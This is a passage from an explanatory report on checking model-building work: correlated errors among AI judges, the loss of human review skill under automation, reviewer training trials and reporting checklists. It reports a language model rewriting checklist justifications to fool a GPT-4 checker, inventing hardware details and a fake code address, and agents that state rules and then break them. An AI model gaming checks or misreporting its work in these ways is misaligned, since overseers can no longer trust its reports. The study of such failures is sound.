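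Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

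Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, this would rise to 2.1%, about four times as often. The maximum is 5%, reached if the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the stronger one accepts and so adds no protection.

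In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed how often they accepted the same false claim. Each checker's accuracy also mattered, and a more independent checker could be less accurate.

Automated checks can detect some shared errors without access to the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so a consistency check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

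Adding more judges brings less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that using more judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots. It also finds that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed set of checks more often, so a company that upgrades its agents needs to remeasure its checker's error rate.

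### Why extra checks still help

Human experts share mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test cases and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

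Voting still made the programs much more reliable. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one language model had written all of them.

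Another study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), found that strong models make considerably different mistakes when judging whether agents' work meets a list of requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. One model was too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But low overlap does not prove that the models err independently. If overlap means the number of errors two models share divided by the number made by at least one of them, independent models that were each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by only 11%.

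A second model is usually worth having, especially if it comes from another company. In the test by Bao and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the post-admission columns that GPT-6-astra used, so it might have caught GPT-6-astra's leak. But in a majority vote, three agents that all included the return code would outvote one that left it out.

### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

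Even a checker that makes independent errors can weaken oversight by changing how much skill an organisation chooses to maintain. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out a mathematical model of this. It uses the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

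The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) = −1.645. A reviewer who flags half of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who flags every model catches every error but shows no ability to tell faulty models from sound ones, so d′ has to account for false alarms.

If several sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up:

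total d′² = baseline d′² + human skill d′² + checker d′²

The baseline is what people without special training would notice. The squares add because d′² is proportional to the precision of the evidence (one divided by its variance), and the precisions of independent measurements add when they are combined optimally. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a checker with a d′ of 4 therefore have a combined d′ of 5.

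In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the baseline contributes 0.25, human skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25, for a total of 8.96. The square root of the total is d′, here 2.99. With false alarms held at 5%, the organisation detects 91% of errors, which is the share of the standard normal curve below 2.99 − 1.645 = 1.35. If the checker fails, the total drops to 2.71 and d′ to about 1.645, so people detect 50% of the errors.

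Gan and Gan then let the organisation decide how much to spend on keeping its staff skilled. Skill fades by 15% per period, and practice and training restore it at a cost. The checker is out of action 20% of the time in the long run. The organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and foresees the loss of skill, so neither carelessness nor short-sightedness explains the results. The table compares three checkers after a long period without a failure:

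| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (d′²) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation detects more errors when the checker works but far fewer when it fails. The organisation stops practising because extra skill adds little while the checker works, when keeping skill at 5.12 instead of 0.48 would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same extra skill raises detection from 53% to 87%.

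The strongest checker is still the best choice overall. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. But during the interruptions themselves, it misses 41.3% if it had been using the strongest checker and 23.0% if it had been using the weakest. Good everyday results are therefore not evidence that staff could take over when a plan relies on them to do so.

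Incentives can make this worse. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps skill at 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails. An organisation can partly compensate for lower skill by flagging more work as suspect. If the one with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work, it initially detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. An organisation could also postpone decisions until the checker works again, which the hospital could easily do with a new readmission model.

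### The reserve needed before training helps

An organisation that promises to retrain its staff if the checker fails must still rely on their existing skill until the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, the required level of skill is 1, skill fades by a tenth each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If the periods are months and the checker fails in January, the staff have to manage on existing skill from January through April.

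A team that starts at exactly 1 will be at 0.90 in February, 0.81 in March and 0.729 in April. To be at 1 in April, it has to start at

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day of the failure, the team therefore needs 37% more skill than the requirement. For a survival rate q and a delay of L periods, the starting level is the requirement divided by q^(L−1). The team can start lower if trainees are already due to finish training during those months, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. The organisation would have to estimate the rate of loss and the delay from its own staff, for instance with repeated tests that include planted errors.

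### Where the model may not apply

All the detection rates in the table are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of failures for illustration and did not estimate them from real organisations. Their model shows that a sensible organisation could end up in this position, but not that any has. Evidence of weaker unaided performance among doctors and pilots is consistent with the model but does not show that this mechanism was the cause.

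The result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, meaning that a better checker makes extra skill less valuable. In this model, that always holds if the false-alarm limit is above 2.28%. Under a stricter limit, skill and a weak checker can each make the other more valuable. Suppose the limit is 1% and the baseline is still 0.25. Without a checker, one unit of skill raises detection from 3% to 11%, a gain of 8 percentage points. With a weak checker that also contributes one unit, the same skill raises detection from 11% to 20%, a gain of 9 points. Skill and the checker reinforce each other in this way only where detection is below 50%. A tool could also make expertise more valuable in ways that the formula leaves out, for example by producing a log that only an expert can interpret.

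Adding the squares assumes that the evidence is independent. If the reviewer and the checker both rely on the same faulty reference, together they will do worse than the sum suggests. The published heart-attack models could mislead both, since a person and a language model could each learn from them that a score of 0.89 is normal. Adding the squares also leaves out automation bias, because it assumes that people fully use their own judgment while the checker is running.

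The most important limit for model development is that recovery depends on the organisation knowing the checker has failed. In the table, recovery begins at once because everyone notices the interruption and training starts. But a checker with no rule about when clerks fill in a column keeps approving models that contain the return code, so nobody sees a reason to start retraining people.

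## Whether training in methods improves the detection of errors

A hospital that wants its staff to catch the return code could send them on a course to learn that a model may use only information that exists at the moment of prediction. But an analyst who can state this rule may not apply it when she builds her own model, and one who applies it may not notice when a colleague or an AI agent has broken it. Oversight depends mostly on noticing errors in others' work, which is also the hardest of the three abilities to test because someone has to prepare faulty work and count the errors people miss.

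Access to a rule does not ensure that researchers follow it. Many of the researchers whose studies Ramadan and colleagues reviewed had ignored a written warning about diagnosis codes. Even people who teach a rule may not know it well, like the methods teachers who misread p-values.

### Statistical rules and everyday problems

The most encouraging evidence comes from psychology. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate of the population it comes from. The 347 participants were adults and high school students from New Jersey. In the full training, which took about 25 minutes, participants read an explanation, watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples.

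Participants then wrote answers to everyday problems, 15 of which involved the law. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and concludes that someone who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. People without training used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers, and people with the full training did so in 64%. Of those answers, 54% used the idea correctly in the untrained group and 71% in the trained group. A one-sentence statement of the law with a brief example made almost no difference.

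The training carried over to new subjects. In a second experiment, students who had seen examples about subjects such as sport or academic results improved about as much on other kinds of problem. The training also did not make people complain about small samples everywhere. On three of the seven problems where that complaint would have been wrong, about 16% of trained people made it, compared with 10% of untrained people. On the other four, there was little or no difference.

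However, the test came straight after the training, and its instructions mentioned that the law might help. An analyst reviewing a model gets no such hint. To test people without one, Fong and colleagues phoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, for what sounded like a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following year. Luck is part of the answer, because a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good season. The share who gave a statistical explanation was 16% in the first week and 37% in the last.

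That is a real improvement, although most students still missed the point at the end of the course. The study had no comparison group of students taking other courses. The course made no difference on two other questions. In one of them, students had to criticise a study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance, the task most like reviewing someone else's research.

Longer training seems to help more. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. Psychology and medical students became better at reasoning about statistics and research methods, while law and chemistry students did not. At the University of California, Los Angeles, third-year students in the social branches of psychology scored 64% and first-years scored 41%, after adjusting for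 admission test scores. Those groups had only 15 and 17 students, but the result is consistent with the one from Michigan.

Lehman and colleagues think the difference comes from practice with causes that are uncertain and hard to separate. Medical students, for example, had to decide whether a test was worth paying for, given how often it gave a false result. Chemistry students rarely met such problems in their first two years.

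One of the test questions comes close to checking someone else's work. A mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to pick, from four options, the fact that most weakened this claim, which was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. But recognising a flaw on a list is much easier than realising, unprompted, that a comparison is missing.

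### Nine planted errors

A trial at the medical journal BMJ tested whether training helps people find errors without a list. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 609 of the journal's reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The reviewers received three papers, one before the training and two after. Each was a published report of a randomised trial into which the researchers had inserted nine major errors and five minor ones.

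Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training. The later results were:

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
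| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find about one more error, but they still missed about six. On the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' initial results and for multiple comparisons.

Schroter and colleagues conclude that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared by the third paper. The trained groups still found slightly more errors than before, so the result doesn't show that they forgot what they had learned. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. The third paper may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have learned from the first two.

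Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures appear to come from the third paper in the same BMJ trial, so they don't independently confirm its results, but they suggest that a small benefit lasted. Cochrane has low certainty in this result.

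Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. The return code may also be hard to find, since that takes knowledge of the context too.

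Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right decision, but every test paper was faulty, so the trial could not show whether trained reviewers would also reject more sound papers. The number of specific errors reviewers named is better evidence of skill, because a reviewer would not find the flaw in the randomisation just by being harsher.

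### Confidence and accuracy in checking AI

Courses on using AI often teach people to check its output, but many don't measure how many errors people catch. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) asked students to rate their confidence in eight skills before and after the course. Their confidence in detecting hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) rose the most, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The significance tests used only 26 students who had completed both surveys, and confidence ratings do not show whether students caught more false statements.

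People can badly misjudge how well they work with AI. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Similarly, about four in five of the BMJ reviewers who took either form of training expected their reviews to improve.

Training that improves some test scores doesn't always improve others. The trainees in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) did better on quizzes about each unit they had studied, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, with 13 people in the first. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but not on the items about recognising persuasion by an AI.

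*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got sound advice in all six cases, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Since only half the cases had bad advice, the gap on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap.

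All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial shows only that doctors can still make mistakes after 20 hours of training.

Training has worked better when people can see the clues. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), experts briefly taught analysts to spot flaws in AI-generated images, and the analysts got better at telling these from real photographs. Earlier training with faces had improved people's detection of fakes but made them more likely to distrust real pictures. A written list of clues, with no examples or feedback, had produced no significant improvement. Teachers of modelling could also use examples, but the evidence of a leak may lie outside the table, unlike the flaws in an image, which are visible in the image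 itself.

No published trial appears to have taught one group to find leakage, left a similar group untaught, and tested both on the same faulty models. *LeakageDetector* (2025) came close. Its participants received an hour-long tutorial on leakage before trying a tool that finds it in code, but the study evaluated only the tool.

*Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices debugging a machine learning script with ChatGPT, explains why ordinary programming lessons may not be enough. A programmer can usually confirm a repair by running the code and its tests, but in machine learning several faults can interact, and the person has to work out whether a change has really improved the model.

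### Practice on deliberate bugs

Some teachers now give students faulty code on purpose. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in words and an AI model wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the system prompted the model to add a realistic bug, such as a sorting loop that starts at the wrong position. It then showed the student a version that ran but failed the tests. Because the system tried to add a bug to each new correct answer, students could rarely finish by prompting the AI again and usually had to read and repair the code themselves.

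When a student's first bug was planted, the student's next attempt succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the AI's own code had failed. Planted bugs needed smaller repairs because the system added them to otherwise correct code, so the difference does not show that they are better for learning. Many students said they had gained practice in understanding and debugging code, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether they found more bugs later.

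The exercise also left out the step that matters most for silent failures, which is suspecting that there is a problem. The analyst with the return code has to do this before looking for a cause. The students already knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes and could see from a failed test when it had, so they practised only finding the cause of a known problem.

*BugSpotter* (2024) gives students a description of what a program should do and a faulty version of it, and asks them to find an input on which it will fail. They must predict the failure before they see it. The study examined how hard the exercises were, not whether students later catch more errors in other code. Alenezi proposes a curriculum in which engineers learn to delegate work to AI agents and verify the result, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it empirically.

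A related idea is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them give their own answer first. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI but did not improve appropriate reliance. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but did not become better at choosing which answers to accept. Whether a course built around such exercises would teach that judgment over several months seems to be untested.

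### Training everyone or using a specialist

If short courses add so little, having someone with years of training check each project might be better. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors tend to give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, and it suggests that journals hire statistical editors to vet every manuscript. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* also argues for specialised reviewers, and speculates that it may be too late to teach researchers to review by the time they start doing it.

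This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial, because people who choose years of statistical training may already have been more careful. Editors' ratings also don't measure how many errors a reviewer found. Trials that add an expert reviewer have used real journal manuscripts, which contain an unknown number of errors, so these trials can't give a detection rate.

The choice also depends on how much work there is to check. Suppose a hospital group builds 400 models a year and 80 contain a serious error. If its staff catch 24% of these errors, the share that untrained reviewers caught in the second BMJ paper, they will miss 61. Training that raises the share to 35%, as the self-teaching package did, would reduce the number missed to 52. Suppose the group instead employs a specialist who catches 60% of the errors that the staff miss. The specialist would also reduce the number missed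 to 52 by reviewing a random 100 of the models, or to 24 by reviewing all 400.

If AI agents then quadrupled the number of models, training would prevent about 35 missed errors, while a specialist who could still review only 100 models would prevent nine. The estimate for training assumes that ordinary staff would still have time to check every model, which they probably would not. The specialist could prevent more than nine by reviewing the riskiest models instead of a random sample.

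A statistician who joins a project as co-author can prevent errors that a reviewer would only find later, for example by separating the test data before anyone fills in missing values. But a statistician might not know how clerks use the return code. Someone who manages the hospital's records is the right specialist for errors involving that code, and an hour of that person's time might help more than a course for the whole team.

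There is good evidence that a short course with an explanation and worked examples teaches people to know a rule and recognise where it applies. It is less clear that they then apply the rule to their own work. The phone survey and the graduate students' results suggest that longer training helps, but neither study examined the participants' own analyses. The best evidence on finding errors in other people's work is the BMJ trial, where training helped reviewers find about one more error in nine. Years of specialised training may help considerably more, but the evidence for this is so far only correlational.

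## What reporting checklists change

A hospital can't turn every analyst into a specialist, but it can require each of them to answer a fixed list of questions before releasing a model. A reporting checklist sets out what authors must state about how they carried out a study or built a model. Medical journals have used these checklists since the 1990s, and machine learning researchers have since written several for their field.

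A checklist may lead authors to reconsider a decision as they write it down, and it gives readers a written answer to check. Authors may then report more, do the work better or catch more errors, but any one of these can happen without the others. For example, an analyst could report that she filled in missing values using all 10,000 stays but not correct the mistake. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that most evaluations of checklists measure how well authors report their work, not whether anyone can reproduce it.

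### Checklists for machine learning

Kapoor and Narayanan designed their "model info sheets" to prevent leakage. Researchers answer 21 questions to argue that the test data stayed separate from the training data at every step, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the claim is about. Most papers that use machine learning to support a scientific claim make none of these arguments in full.

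*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which range from the study's goals to its limitations and include three on leakage. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, so it would apply if the hospital published its readmission model. According to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, authors who follow TRIPOD+AI define their predictors and explain how and when they measured them.

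NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a paper checklist with 15 questions. Authors answer each one with yes, no or not applicable and justify their answer. One question covers training details, including how authors split their data, but none covers whether the predictors are legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues point out that research on new methods tends to go wrong in different ways from research that uses a model to support a scientific claim.

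### Filling in the leakage items for the readmission model

The table gives the three leakage items in REFORMS, with answers that the hospital's analyst might write.

| Item | An answer that sounds acceptable | What she must notice to answer truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation and modelling use only the training data | The tool held back a random fifth of the stays | Whether she filled in missing laboratory results before the tool split the table |
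| The author has dealt with duplicates and related records | Each row is a different stay | A patient who came back may have two stays in the table, one in each part |
| Every predictor is legitimate and does not cause leakage | Every column comes from the hospital's own records | Clerks fill in the return code only after the patient comes back |

None of the answers in the middle column is a lie. An analyst who never asked how clerks use the return code could write the third in good faith. The item helps only if it prompts her to ask. Kapoor and Narayanan's info sheets also let authors justify a whole set of predictors with one argument, which is sensible when there are hundreds but makes a single bad one easy to miss. If the analyst had to state when staff record each value, as TRIPOD+AI seems to require, she would find it harder to be vague.

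Another REFORMS item, which isn't about leakage, might expose the return code more reliably. It requires authors to report the percentage of missing data separately for each outcome. The return code is blank for 5% of the patients who came back and 100% of those who did not. Anyone who saw those two numbers would want to know why they differed so much, even without knowing what the column meant. But the item does not require a figure for each column. If the table had 50 columns and no other gaps, the overall percentages would be 0.1% and 2%, which look harmless.

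Kapoor and Narayanan tried their info sheets on the four civil-war papers that contained leakage and concluded that the sheets would have revealed every error. They had written the sheets and already knew the errors. The test therefore shows that the sheets contain the right questions, but the papers' authors might still have answered them wrongly.

REFORMS covers scientific research and excludes models that an organisation builds for its own use. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such an organisation can often see whether the predictions come true, which is a better test than a checklist. The hospital could discover within a couple of months that about 14% of the patients it had given a 1% chance of returning had come back. But somebody would have to compare the predictions with the outcomes, and by then the nurses would have missed two months of calls.

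### Do authors report more?

The longest record comes from CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996 for randomised clinical trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than papers in other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, and five of these differences were statistically significant. For example, papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe properly how the researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients.

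None of these evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random, so the endorsing journals may have had stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors also lead the CONSORT group. On the other hand, a journal counted as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, so strict enforcement might have a larger effect.

A randomised trial gave a much less encouraging result. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, studied 1,689 animal research manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. For a randomly chosen half, the journal asked authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist for animal studies, giving the page number for each item. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript belonged to, then scored the accepted papers on 38 items.

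No paper in either group met every item, though that is a very demanding standard. Of the 38 items, only the one on how the animals were kept clearly improved, with the share of papers describing this properly rising from 52% to 74%. The items on random assignment, blinding and sample size, which matter more to whether a result is right, did not clearly improve.

PLOS ONE never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors faced no consequence for a wrong answer. Hair and colleagues cite a study of ten Nature journals that required authors to complete a different checklist when revising their papers. Reporting in those journals improved significantly compared with similar journals. That study was not randomised, but the two results suggest that it matters how seriously a journal treats the answers.

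Machine learning conferences provide larger numbers but no randomised trial. Kapoor and colleagues cite Pineau's evaluation of the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, which found that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist, over 75% did. The programme also included a new policy that encouraged authors to submit their code, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase.

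Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the rise began years before the first of these conferences introduced a checklist. For seven kinds of information at each conference, the team compared how much reporting improved per year before and after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Reporting improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

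The clearest exception was the description of computer hardware. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that included it had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, then rose by 11.7. Of the seven items, the data split is the most relevant to leakage, and reporting of it sped up only at NeurIPS.

This method would miss a sudden jump in the checklist's first year, and the NeurIPS programme's own figures look like such a jump. Some kinds of information also had little room to improve, such as the use of open datasets, which had reached 91% by 2024. The checklist may have increased code sharing at NeurIPS, but much of the long-term change would probably have happened without it.

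Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They inferred the rise from how many papers shared code and data, using success rates from an earlier study of 22 papers. They did not rerun any experiments themselves.

Papers on medical prediction models still leave out a lot. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies, found that the studies met 60% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. All of them discussed their limitations, but only half properly reported how they measured their predictors, the item most relevant to the return code.

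*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* scored machine learning studies on TRIPOD+AI and other studies on the original TRIPOD checklist. Of the machine learning studies, 23% met the item on the source of their data, compared with 90% of the others. But half of them met the item on preparing and selecting predictors, compared with 6% of the others. Differences between the two checklists may explain some of these gaps. Many of the studies in both reviews probably predate TRIPOD+AI, so their scores measure how much information was missing, not whether the checklist helped.

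### When a language model checks the answers

If journals don't have time to compare checklists with papers, a language model could do it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that did this for authors before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline. Authors submitted 234 papers with completed checklists, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements.

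Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. Inaccuracy came up in 20 of the 52 responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14. The assistant marked 8 to 13 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, so authors could learn little from a mark about whether anything was wrong.

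Most of the planned changes concerned reporting. In the 35 responses that described changes, 14 authors said they would expand their checklist justifications, six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing, and two said they would correct a wrong checklist answer. The team lists no one who planned to fix a mistake in an experiment. Authors submitted a paper a second time in 40 cases, and more than half of the justifications they rewrote at least doubled in length.

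Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could fool the assistant. They had another language model rewrite the justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model invented a description of hardware and a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes as checkers than GPT-4 did, but they would also write more convincing justifications.

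A language model can also assess the paper directly, without relying on the author's answers. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) describes a system that looks for checklist information in research papers. Its agreement with human assessors was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. That may be good enough to pick out papers for a person to read, but the system assesses only what the authors reported.

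### Statcheck at journals

Statcheck, the program that recalculates p-values, doesn't rely on what authors say about their own work. Nuijten and Wicherts later compared two psychology journals that had introduced statcheck into peer review with two similar journals that had not. Inconsistent p-values, including those that could change a conclusion, declined considerably faster at the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, and other policy changes may have contributed. Even so, this is more direct evidence of fewer errors than the checklist studies provide, because the comparison counted mistakes in published results.

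Statcheck works because the article contains everything needed for the calculation. An author can correct an error without understanding it, and an editor doesn't have to be a statistician to ask for the correction. A modelling tool could similarly print the share of missing values in every column for each outcome automatically, so that the hospital would not depend on the analyst thinking to calculate it.

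### Can anyone tick every box?

An author who doesn't understand a question can still answer yes, and many authors seem to put little effort into their answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 checklists published with papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Authors who answer no are supposed to explain why. In the conference's main track, about 45% of 2,074 such explanations were blank or no more than ten words long.

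Length is a crude measure, since "we used only public data" may be all a reader needs. Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question and yes to a question that depended on it. For instance, some said they had not used or created any datasets, software or similar materials, then said they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives the rate as 6%, but these counts support the higher figure.)

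Authors may also have a reason to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. That could be because better papers do more of what the checklist recommends, but some authors gave the same answer to every question. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that such a minimum could easily produce longer explanations without changing the research.

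AI makes checklists even easier to complete. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model selects the right checklist for a manuscript and fills it in. This saves time and may catch omissions, but an author who accepts the tool's answers no longer has to think about the questions. An AI agent that built a model could also fill in the checklist itself. In the post-training benchmark, agents often stated a rule correctly and then broke it, so a correct answer from an agent is weak evidence that its code follows the rule.

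In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) object that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". They accept that checklists help honest researchers avoid mistakes, but note that someone who made up their results could complete the REFORMS checklist just as easily. They propose that an independent service sign a record of each experiment as it runs, so that authors cannot alter the numbers afterwards. They have built a tool to do this.

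Such a record could expose selective reporting, because it would include how many runs the authors made with the tool and how many they kept. It would not help with the return code, because the hospital's model really did score 0.975 and the proposed rules forbid the service from looking at the data.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that false answers on an info sheet could falsely reassure reviewers, and that subtle leaks may go unnoticed if neither a paper's authors nor its reviewers know machine learning. They reply that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than an omission. A reader who has the code and data can compare the answer with what the authors did.

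That reply depends on readers having the code and data, and promises to share them are often broken. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would provide data on request; 93% did not. The reply also depends on someone checking the answers. If one of the 32 REFORMS answers is false, a reviewer who checks four at random has a 12.5% chance of picking it. A reviewer who always checks the three leakage items would be certain to check a false answer about the predictors.

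A reviewer who doesn't know how the hospital records its data can't check the answer just by looking at it. But if the analyst has to write that "the hospital knows every value in these columns, including the return code, when the patient goes home", a records clerk could tell her it is wrong.

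## Required practice, tests with planted errors, and audits of understanding

A completed checklist doesn't show whether the analyst would catch the next return code by herself. Nuclear power and aviation have faced a similar problem for decades, because their staff must be ready to take over from machines that rarely fail. Regulators in both industries require staff to have practiced recently.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

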